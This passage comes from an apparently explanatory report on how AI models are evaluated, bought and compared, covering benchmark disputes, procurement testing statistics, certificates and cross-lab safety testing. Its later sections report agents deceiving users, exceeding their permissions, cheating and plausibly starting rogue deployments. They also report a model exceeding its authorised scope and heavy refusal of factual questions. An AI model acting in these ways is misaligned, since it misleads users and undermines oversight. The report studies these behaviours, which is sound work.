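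Picking the better of two different versions is also a normal part of product development, and a developer could fairly argue that the winner deserves its higher score. But the winner may be better only at pleasing Arena voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. Entering versions privately gives a developer more of this data. Arena also did not guarantee that the ranked version was the one customers could use.

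Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking. The researchers recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private entries at a time. A company that commissions its own evaluation can follow the same principle by stating how many versions it tested and how it chose the one it reported.

### OpenAI, Epoch AI and FrontierMath

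A company can also improve its score by changing how it runs the test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a model it hadn't yet released, had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models such as GPT-4 had solved less than 2%. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it solved about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025).

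Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. OpenAI hadn't made up its higher figure, but the two organisations had used different test protocols (the fixed tasks, prompts, tools, number of attempts, budget and scoring for a test). Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or better supporting software. OpenAI might also have used a different set of problems, since an earlier release of FrontierMath had 180 problems and the one Epoch AI used had 290.

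The model had also changed. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI described the released o3 as "tuned for speed". The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different reasoning test, also found the released model significantly weaker than the earlier preview. It remains unclear how much of the gap came from the model and how much from the protocol.

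A smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's score of more than 32%, achieved with a programming tool, with Epoch AI's 11% on its own set-up. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI commented that the public probably had no way to get the higher performance. If so, the lower score was more useful to customers.

Epoch AI's independence came into question in January 2025. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 held-out tasks. Evaluators keep held-out tasks secret so that nobody can train or tune a model on them. Epoch AI was still finalising the held-out set when it published the explanation.

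Epoch AI could not disclose OpenAI's involvement without its permission, which came only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who had contributed problems did not know who was paying. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Outsiders had no good way to check whether OpenAI kept the promise.

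The arrangement still left Epoch AI free to test any model on the problems and publish the results. The funding gave readers good reason to be suspicious, but it didn't stop Epoch AI from publishing, three months later, a score for o3 that was less than half of its funder's headline figure.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best result on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Leading models now have little room to outscore one another on it.

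### Test conditions that change between releases

Developers also change test conditions between releases, which makes progress hard to judge. For example, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off extended reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 runs, and for Opus 4.7 it averaged five. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks, and Google averaged ten runs on Gemini 3.

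Some of these changes affect scores more than others. Averaging 25 runs instead of five makes a score steadier without raising it on average, whereas turning on reasoning can raise it. Leaving out tasks can also change the score. A model that solves 350 of the 500 tasks scores 70%, but if it failed all 23 tasks missing from the smaller set, it would score 73.4% on that set. That 3.4-point gain is the largest possible for a model at this level, and the real effect is probably smaller, but companies advertise leads of that size.

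Such changes can be innocent. For example, some runs may fail in the last days before a launch, and the company may report the average of those that worked. A company that wants to advertise an improvement can avoid the problem by retesting its old model under the new conditions.

The methods behind outside rankings change. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes a combined "Intelligence Index", gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points on 3 September 2026. On 27 October the same model scored 57. The index had changed twice in between, so the model hadn't necessarily become worse.

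In the first of two changes to its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed a science test that had become too easy and gave more weight to held-out tasks, to make the index harder for developers to game. It had previously delayed updates to keep the index stable during major launches. After the second change, 60% of the index relied on private test sets or held-out answers, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Both changes probably made the index a better guide to quality, but they also mean that a vendor's October score isn't comparable with a rival's from September.

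### Outside rankings in the launches of 2026

OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned" and reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published the same day, put the model level with its predecessor and 5 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Two weeks later, Epoch AI's combined index ranked GPT-6 Astra first, with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164. Epoch AI's *AI in math* adds that it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. OpenAI could therefore cite independent results to support its claim to have the most intelligent model, and Anthropic could cite others to dispute it.

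In November, two evaluations ranked GPT-6.2 Astra differently. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed it behind Claude Fable 5.2. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, placed it first overall, though they judged it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, where they expect the best models to be most valuable. They deliberately left out government and real estate, so a housing association would learn little from it. Artificial Analysis gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of its index each, but a law firm that never writes code would want different weights.

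OpenAI's November launch relied heavily on tests that other organisations designed. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists several, including a scientific index from Vals and a test of legal work. OpenAI said Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks. It also disclosed that Fable 5.2's published results excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model. Cost is a large part of the company's pitch, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* stresses that both models achieve better results with less output.

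When a launch announcement cites an outside benchmark, it matters who ran it, because a developer that runs the test itself also chooses the settings, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath in 2024. The benchmark's creator may also have commercial ties to the developer. OpenAI cited FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding benchmark that makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's index. Its creator, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin, and OpenAI's September announcement included a testimonial about using GPT-6 Astra in Devin. Cognition has a reason to build a good test because it needs to know which models code well, but it also does business with companies whose models it ranks.

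Rankings like Artificial Analysis's have one advantage over a commissioned evaluation: they can cover any model that the public can use, so a developer can't easily hide a poor result. They partly substitute for the attentive buyers in the unravelling model. Rankings don't help a small company like Larkfield, whose specialised product appears in none of them. Larkfield has to commission its own test or let customers run theirs.

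### Do outside scores bring in sales?

There is little public evidence that outside results win customers. Singh and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena as having great influence over the media, the AI industry and academic research, but they did not measure its effect on purchases. Developers clearly think that scores matter, since Meta tested 27 model versions on it. They may be right, but quoting a good score in a launch announcement takes almost no effort, so the fact that developers do it is only weak evidence that it attracts customers.

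Revenue figures don't show whether benchmark results win customers. Todd notes that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, while benchmark scores were also climbing fast. Better models would raise both sales and scores, even if no customer ever looked at a ranking. Single launches are just as hard to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra and was priced 20% lower, so an increase in sales could come from either change.

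A company can work out how many extra sales would cover the cost of an evaluation. Suppose Larkfield can have its miss rate tested for £30,000 and earns £6,000 in profit from each contract. It needs five more contracts to break even. If it pitches to 50 housing associations a year and normally wins 10, it would have to win 15, raising its success rate from 20% to 30%. That is a large increase to expect from citing a test result in a brochure. It is more plausible if several associations have already said they won't buy without a test, so Larkfield should ask them before it commissions one. It should also ask how soon a software update would make them want a new result.

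### Safety results as a selling point

OpenAI's September announcement made both a capability claim and a safety claim, but for safety it highlighted a different kind of evidence, a first-party test. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in none, which may well be a real improvement.

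As with Larkfield's gas leaks, a result of zero means little without the number of cases. If OpenAI had run 100, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, and a customer who ran 10,000 equally awkward tasks a day could see up to 300 failures. Capability scores are easier to use because leading models fail often enough that a modest number of tasks can show differences between them. Serious safety failures are usually rarer, so ranking two fairly safe models would take far more cases.

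Customers also have trouble checking safety for themselves. Someone who buys a poor coding assistant will notice within weeks and can switch to a rival. In Akerlof's account, brand names let buyers punish sellers in this way. However, a customer may use a model for years without encountering a rare but dangerous failure. This makes outside evidence more valuable for safety than for capability, but it also means a developer loses few customers by not providing any.

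Allowing an outside test can even count against a company. OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol, and the resulting report publicised the model's cheating. Buyers who overlook a lack of outside testing may think worse of OpenAI than of a company whose model was never tested. High scores for some abilities can also attract customers and cause alarm at the same time. For example, a model that is good at finding ways into software is useful to both security teams and criminals.

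Safety results work best as signals when the buyer would suffer from the failure and the failure is common enough to measure. A housing association, for example, has to answer to its tenants, so it will pay more for software that misses fewer gas leaks. It has much less reason to pay extra for software whose underlying model is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon.

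## Comparing products before buying

A company choosing between AI products can consult public rankings, which vendors like to quote in their marketing, but these rarely test the work the company needs done. It can also ask vendors how well their products perform, test the products itself, or pay an outsider to test them. Asking vendors is the cheapest of these three, and local governments in the United States have tried it on a large scale.

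### What vendors disclose when buyers ask

The GovAI Coalition, a collaboration of US state and local governments with more than 600 member organisations, asks vendors to complete a "FactSheet" of 23 open-ended questions about what a product is for and how they built and tested it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined how useful FactSheets are to buyers. They interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies, and analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers scored each FactSheet from 1 to 3 on how much it revealed.

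Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got top marks. They did worse on training data, where 22 got the lowest score. More than half, 21, gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy but gave no figure. Vendors that gave figures seldom described the test behind them. One reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". None had used a public dataset, so a buyer had little basis for comparing one vendor's figure with another's.

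The interviews help explain the gaps. Vendors saw the FactSheet partly as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. They also feared that competitors would obtain technical details through public records requests. Many vendors build on another company's model, so they couldn't describe its training data. Some buyers had little interest in technical detail.

A vendor that leaves an answer blank may still have tested its product, since it may keep its results for serious buyers. In the unravelling model, though, buyers would think less of those 21 vendors for their silence. In practice, the coalition mainly checked that FactSheets were complete and left each government to interpret the answers. Kuehnert and colleagues, who worked closely with the coalition's leaders, advised it not to base its quality certification on FactSheets alone. They recommend using the answers to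 start a conversation with vendors and adding audits, pilots or tests. A buyer can therefore use a questionnaire to draw up a shortlist, but will need to test the products on it before choosing one.

### Setting up a fair test

Suppose an insurer wants software that reads claim letters, extracts the policy number and the date and type of loss, and sends each letter to the right team. Before watching any demonstrations, the insurer should write down what counts as a correct result, which errors matter most and what each kind of error costs. Otherwise, the vendor with the best demonstration may set the criteria. Claims staff know which mistakes cause trouble, while IT and legal staff will notice other problems.

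The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, but much of its advice would also suit private buyers. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires agencies to involve staff from several fields and, as far as practicable, to test the products vendors offer. It also recommends demonstrations that closely match real working conditions, including the agency's own network.

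The next step is to collect test tasks from real work. The insurer could take a random sample of last year's letters, including the badly scanned ones. If it asks staff for examples instead, they will probably remember the strange cases and forget the routine ones. Rare but serious cases belong in a separate set with its own score, as with Larkfield's gas leaks. Two experienced employees should then label each letter independently. If they disagree on 5% of the letters, a two-point gap between products may only reflect which employee's answers were treated as correct.

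The vendors should not see these letters in advance. OMB says that the data for an agency's own evaluations should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to the data the system will handle in use. Truong, Wang and colleagues give an early example of the problem with public tasks in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* They cite a 2023 check in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from a programming contest site but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older ones.

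Test items are hard to keep secret when the product runs on the vendor's computers, because the buyer has to send every item to the vendor. The vendor could log the items and later train on them. The contract for the trial should forbid this, and the insurer should keep some letters back for later tests.

The insurer then sets one test protocol for all the products. It should record the exact version of each product and any reference documents the product receives. Identical instructions aren't always fair, because wording that suits one model may handicap another, so the insurer can give every vendor the same 50 practice letters and the same two days to configure its product, then allow no more changes. Each product then processes the same new letters, which the vendors haven't seen, and staff mark the results without knowing which product produced them.

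AI products can give different answers to the same input, so it helps to run each letter several times and average the results. Running 400 letters three times still gives a sample of only 400 letters, because a letter that is hard to read will be hard on every run.

### A worked comparison of two products

Suppose the insurer tests products A and B on the same 400 letters. A handles 82% correctly and B handles 78%.

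| | B correct | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 292 | 36 | 328 |
| A wrong | 20 | 52 | 72 |
| Total | 312 | 88 | 400 |

If each product had processed a separate sample of 400 letters, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.82 × 0.18/400 + 0.78 × 0.22/400), or about 2.8 points. The 4-point gap would then be only about 1.4 standard errors. Two equally good products would show a gap at least that large about 16% of the time.

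Because both products read the same letters, the insurer can use a more sensitive test, called McNemar's test. Both products succeeded or both failed on 344 letters, so those letters don't help the insurer choose. Of the other 56, A alone got 36 right and B alone got 20. If the products were equally good, each of those 56 letters would be like a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √56, or about 7.5. The actual difference is 16, or about 2.1 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

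The paired test is more sensitive here because the two products tend to fail on the same letters. If their failures had been unrelated, they would have differed on about 128 letters instead of 56, and the paired test would also have given about 1.4 standard errors.

Even with pairing, 400 letters is a fairly small sample. If the true gap is 4 points, a test of this size will detect it at the usual 5% significance level only slightly more than half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the insurer would need about 700 shared letters, or about 1,600 per product with separate samples. An insurer comparing five products should retest the top two on new letters, since luck probably contributed to the highest score.

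A costs $0.60 a letter and B costs $0.30, before counting failures. If each failure costs the insurer F dollars, the full cost per letter is 0.60 + 0.18F for A and 0.30 + 0.22F for B. The two are equal when F is $7.50. If an employee can correct each failure for $5, B is cheaper, at $1.40 a letter against $1.50. If each failure costs $20, A is cheaper, at $4.20 against $4.70.

The break-even cost could be anywhere from about $4 to about $85, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the products runs from about 0.4 to 7.6 points. An insurer whose failures cost $2 each can buy B with some confidence. If each failure costs $20, A is probably still the better choice, but the insurer might want to test both products on more letters before signing a long contract.

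Failures also differ in cost. Suppose A's 72 failures include six letters that never reached any team, each causing a customer to miss a deadline at a cost of $400, while B's 88 include only two. If every other failure costs $10, A's full cost is $8.25 a letter and B's is $4.45, even though A has the higher score. But if both products were equally likely to lose letters, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 29% of the time, so the insurer should test both on many more letters of the kind that got lost.

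The evaluation should also keep a separate count of the letters that a product marks as uncertain and passes to a person. Checking these letters still takes staff time, but passing them on does less damage than making an error that nobody notices.

### Retesting when the model changes

The vendor will probably update its product during the contract, so the insurer will need to test it again. OMB requires contract terms that let agencies evaluate a system regularly, for example every quarter. It also encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, and to restore the old version if the new one falls short.

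The insurer can use the paired method again to compare the old and new versions of a product. Suppose an update to A corrects 24 of its previous errors and introduces 22 new ones. The score rises only from 82% to 82.5%, but the result has changed on 46 letters. Employees who had learned which letters to double-check may now be checking the wrong ones. A retest should mix some of the original letters with new ones, in case the originals have leaked.

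A right to retest is of little use if the insurer can't leave the vendor. OMB tells agencies to include contract terms that protect against lock-in to one vendor, such as the right to move their data elsewhere. It also suggests they decide in advance what would make them stop using a system.

### Testing in-house or hiring an outsider

The insurer could run this comparison itself. Processing 400 letters with both products costs $360. If an employee needs five minutes to mark each of the 800 results, the work takes about 67 hours and costs about $4,000 at $60 an hour.

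Suppose the insurer handles 50,000 letters a year, loses $20 on each failure and would have bought B for its lower price. If it buys A because of the test, it saves an expected $0.50 a letter, or $25,000 a year. The in-house test then pays for itself in about nine weeks, not counting the time it takes to prepare. An outside evaluation costing $40,000 would take about 19 months to pay for itself, and the vendor may well have replaced the model by then. If the insurer would have chosen A anyway, neither test saves it any money.

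An outside evaluator is a better choice for work that needs special skills, such as checking whether a fraudster could hide instructions to the software in a claim letter. A vendor may also refuse to show customers how its product works but agree to show an evaluator who promises confidentiality. A public body may want an outside evaluator so that losing bidders can trust the result. The buyer should still define the job and supply the tasks, since an outsider doesn't know which errors the buyer can tolerate.

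British defence and security organisations want AI assurance because errors can be catastrophic, official policy requires it and they need to check vendors' claims, according to Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026). The growing use of AI and the hope of an operational advantage also drive demand. The briefing paper, *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, draws on official guidance and 15 interviews with government and industry. It comes from a centre at the Alan Turing Institute, with support from one at Imperial College London.

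Many organisations use outside evaluators because they lack the staff or money to test products themselves. Some interviewees thought that outsourcing could be cheaper, at least at first, and some thought that vendors' own safety claims lacked independence. One intelligence organisation with plenty of expertise does most of its testing in-house and uses external tools only for specialist tests.

Outsourcing has drawbacks too. Karner and colleagues note that an external test may suit the organisation less well and that the organisation's staff don't learn from it. Security clearance restricts the choice of evaluators, and police forces tend to return to the same few companies that have already passed vetting. One interviewee favoured having the government set the criteria, outside companies test against them, and the government check the result.

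The Ministry of Defence has also set up a "Model Arena", where suppliers compete to show how their models perform on defence tasks. This resembles the insurer's test, though Karner and colleagues warn that AI is hard to test this way once it is part of a larger system, such as an aircraft. Their 15 interviews are good evidence of the reasons organisations give, but too few to show how common each reason is. Some interviewees also worked in industry and may have been selling assurance services themselves.

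### Face recognition as a precedent

If ten insurers receive similar letters, they could share one outside evaluation and pay $4,000 each instead of $40,000. A public body can do something similar for a whole market, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done with its Face Recognition Vendor Test. Truong and colleagues consider that test the gold standard in its field.

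Any vendor can submit an algorithm to NIST. In the 2006 round, NIST tested all of them on the same images in the same computing environment, and kept the images secret so that vendors could not tune their products to the test. It often keeps the images secret even after a round has ended. After testing, NIST publishes detailed reports, which have also examined differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

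NIST reports the rates of two kinds of error. A false match occurs when the software decides that photographs of two different people show the same person. A false non-match occurs when it fails to recognise two photographs of one person. A bank that approves payments by face will worry most about false matches, while a theme park may accept a few of them to avoid turning away season-ticket holders. Each buyer can apply its own costs to the two rates, as the insurer did with A and B. NIST also runs separate tests for different jobs, such as confirming one person's identity and searching for a face in a large collection.

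NIST is trusted partly because it has no commercial stake in the outcome. Truong and colleagues contrast it with Scale AI, which ranks language models on private tests but also supplies training data to developers. If that data resembles the test tasks, Scale AI's clients could gain an advantage even if no one intended it. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping test items secret while publishing what the test measures, how scoring works and the evidence that the test is valid. They rate NIST only "moderate" on this kind of openness because outsiders can see few details of its tasks.

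The precedent suits some AI products better than others. Thousands of buyers need software that can tell whether two photographs show the same person, and the right answer is the same for all of them, but the right team for a claim letter depends on how the insurer organises its teams. A neutral body could therefore compare speech transcription products more easily than products that follow one company's procedures. The body would also need to run each product on its own computers or trust vendors not to keep the test items.

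Even with face recognition, a general test can't show how a system will perform in a particular place. According to Karner and colleagues, British police forces outsourced accuracy and bias tests of live face recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. A buyer who chooses an evaluator for its reputation should ask who will do the work.

### How purchasing rules create demand

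Large buyers can create demand for testing by making it a condition of sale. OMB's requirement that agencies test products covers contracts first advertised around the start of October 2025 or later. It excludes national security systems and ordinary commercial software that includes some AI, such as a word processor. Vendors must give agencies the access and time they need for an evaluation. An agency may instead let the vendor test the product, but it must monitor the testing closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce.

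Neither option requires a third party. A vendor that expects a federal agency to test its product has a reason to hire an evaluator beforehand, but it could also use its own staff. The rule clearly creates demand for testing, but its effect on the market for outside evaluators is less certain.

A second memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers large language models and carries out an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. It sets two principles for the models that agencies buy, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The law firm Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) lists what vendors must supply, including a summary of the model with its benchmark scores and a way for users to report breaches of the principles. The summary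 requirement gives vendors a reason to have scores ready, but they can choose flattering ones, as with the FactSheets.

Individual agencies have since put the principles into their own purchasing rules. The Department of Energy (2026) did so in May, and the Pentagon issued guidance in October (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has a new AI contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" after industry objected. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively and acknowledge uncertainty.

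The clause also lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and suspend a model at any time. Vendors can't know exactly which tests they will face. They must also report, within seven days, any material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model perform worse. A vendor can hardly meet that deadline without testing its product after each update, so this requirement may create more regular demand for evaluation than testing before purchase does.

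Some purchasing rules concern where a model comes from. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' Republican chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose systematic evaluation of Chinese models and a list of the components in each AI product. Contractors don't yet have to follow these recommendations.

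Under a ban, federal contractors would also need to check which model a product was built on. The insurer's test would show how well a product reads letters, but not whether its vendor had built it on a Chinese model. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model, then build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Contractors would therefore need records from their suppliers and perhaps technical checks. Demand for performance tests might fall slightly, since contractors would have no need to compare the banned products.

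The committees also found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is plausible for faults that appear only in rare circumstances, and it is a reason for buyers to get specialist security testing for any model whose source they don't trust. The committees were making a political case, but they also examined internal evaluation records from companies that use the models.

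Their report helps explain why buyers choose these models anyway. Chinese models are cheap, and for a buyer that loses little when a model fails, a low price can outweigh a lower score, as it did for B. But the price may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A buyer's comparison should therefore include the cost of switching later.

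### Certificates that buyers request

Buyers often ask for a certificate before they ask for a test. They commonly request a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. Others want certification to ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security management, or ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management. Kuehnert and colleagues found that public bodies use SOC 2 and ISO certificates as a rough guide to whether a vendor is well run. No comparable certificate covers how a model behaves, whether it is biased or whether it suits a particular job.

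These documents do save work. Without them, a vendor with 200 customers might have to answer 200 security questionnaires, and each customer would have to judge the answers. An accounting firm can also inspect records that the vendor would never show all its customers. The insurer has good reason to ask for a SOC 2 report, because its claim letters contain personal information.

A common objection to certificates is that they become a formality. Karner and colleagues report that some people in British defence and security already see assurance as a "box-ticking" exercise, while others assume that anything their organisation buys has already been through it. The second attitude is probably more dangerous, because buyers who assume this won't run their own tests. The GovAI Coalition's checks show how easily that assumption can be wrong, since a FactSheet could be complete without any performance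 results.

How much a buyer learns from a certificate depends on which vendors can get one. Suppose half the vendors bidding for a contract have sound security, and 90% of them hold a certificate, compared with 60% of the others. A buyer who sees a certificate can raise its estimate that the vendor is sound only from 50% to 60%. A missing certificate is more informative, since only 20% of the vendors without one are sound. If every buyer makes the certificate compulsory and every vendor obtains one, it no longer helps buyers tell vendors apart.

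Certification may still have made buyers safer if weak vendors had to restrict access to customers' data to pass. The objection is therefore weaker for security controls, which an auditor can inspect and a vendor can fix, than for the quality of an AI product. Neither set of interviews measured whether certified vendors had fewer security failures or better products, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

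A buyer who sees a certificate can learn more by asking for the full report behind it. A SOC 2 report, for example, lists the systems the auditor examined and any exceptions they found. It may cover the vendor's main product but not the new AI feature the buyer wants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

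## Testing several companies' models in one research project

Some research projects compare models from several companies and need an evaluator with no stake in the ranking. Suppose a charity funds a university study of whether AI assistants give safe advice about medicines, using models from five labs. Each lab's own figures would come from a different test protocol, so the researchers couldn't compare them directly. If they asked one lab to test all five models, the other four would object.

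A neutral evaluator can also see material that labs would probably not show one another. In February and March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how their staff used those models.

### Why labs agree to take part

A lab that finds its model gives unsafe answers 2% of the time can't tell from its own tests whether that is normal. Running the same tests on rivals' models lets it compare the rates. Outsiders may also test things the lab hadn't thought of. After Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the results reinforced its own findings about its reasoning models, and that some of Anthropic's tests covered less conventional areas, such as whistleblowing.

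Sharing a test also saves labs money, as it would for the ten insurers. The labs can split the cost of designing the test, and each then pays only to run it on its own model.

Labs that join early may get a say in the method. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group designed a safety benchmark for MLCommons, a non-profit whose board includes academics and both large and small companies. Anyone could join the group, which settled design questions by consensus. Staff from Google, Meta and NVIDIA are among the paper's many authors, so a lab that stayed away would have left these decisions to its competitors.

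A company can also look bad if it declines to take part, especially when someone publishes grades anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on public documents, plus survey answers from the companies that responded, so a company that ignores the survey still gets a grade. OpenAI came first for risk assessment partly because it worked with a range of external testers, so taking part in outside tests can improve a company's standing.

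Labs seldom say which of these reasons persuaded them. OpenAI publicly explained the 2025 exercise by saying that it supports "accountable and transparent evaluation", but one would expect a company to say this whatever its motives.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Neither was a neutral third party. Each had a commercial reason to find faults in the other's models, but also a reason to go easy on them, because the other company was testing its models in return.

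Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for misuse, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as making drugs.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. The Claude models were the best at following their original instructions when a user tried to persuade them otherwise, but they did less well than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI also ran 13 simulated tasks designed to elicit scheming, 100 times each, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

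Several of these rankings depended on the set-up. In OpenAI's tests of factual knowledge, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they made few false statements. OpenAI's o3 refused far less often. On questions about real people, it gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. The ranking therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts false statements or correct answers.

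Researchers have to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose two models are right half the time when they answer, but the first answers 30 questions out of 100 and the second answers 90. The first gets 15 right and 15 wrong, and the second gets 45 right and 45 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses half a point, the second model wins by 22.5 points to 7.5. If a wrong answer loses two points, the first model wins by −15 to −45. The charity studying advice about medicines would probably want the heavier penalty.

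OpenAI had also turned off web browsing for these questions. It says all the models score extremely well with browsing on. A customer whose assistant can search the web would therefore notice little of this difference.

In another test, each model had to act as a maths tutor and never give away the answer, however much the student pleaded. Sonnet 4 without reasoning was among the best performers and beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. An evaluator who assumed that reasoning always helps and tested every model only with it on would have missed Sonnet's result. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", an extra channel for instructions that Claude lacked, and OpenAI left it out to keep the comparison even. When OpenAI included it, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. The even comparison therefore understated how well GPT-4.1 could perform for a business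 in practice.

Scoring errors can also distort a ranking. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions, disguised each in about 20 ways and had an automatic grader score the answers. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read many of the answers and concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap. The grader tended to miss subtle refusals, which were more common from Claude. For example, when a landlord asked how to disguise discrimination against tenants, Opus 4 listed lawful ways to screen applicants, and the grader marked the answer as a failure.

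OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a correction that favoured a competitor. It also warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions, because it knew its own models better and had made only small changes to its tests.

### METR's assessment of four developers

METR's 2026 exercise came closer to a neutral comparison, since METR takes no money from AI companies. According to its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), an earlier assessment of GPT-5 gave METR the idea of extending this kind of work across the industry.

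METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's systems. The companies also described their monitoring to METR and privately reported incidents in which agents had misbehaved.

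METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived users or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or make it look finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

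In an update for its donors, METR calls this project the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. Given the audience, the claim may be partly promotional. Still, METR could put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed, which it credits to the breadth of the analysis and the depth of its access.

### Rules for a fair comparison

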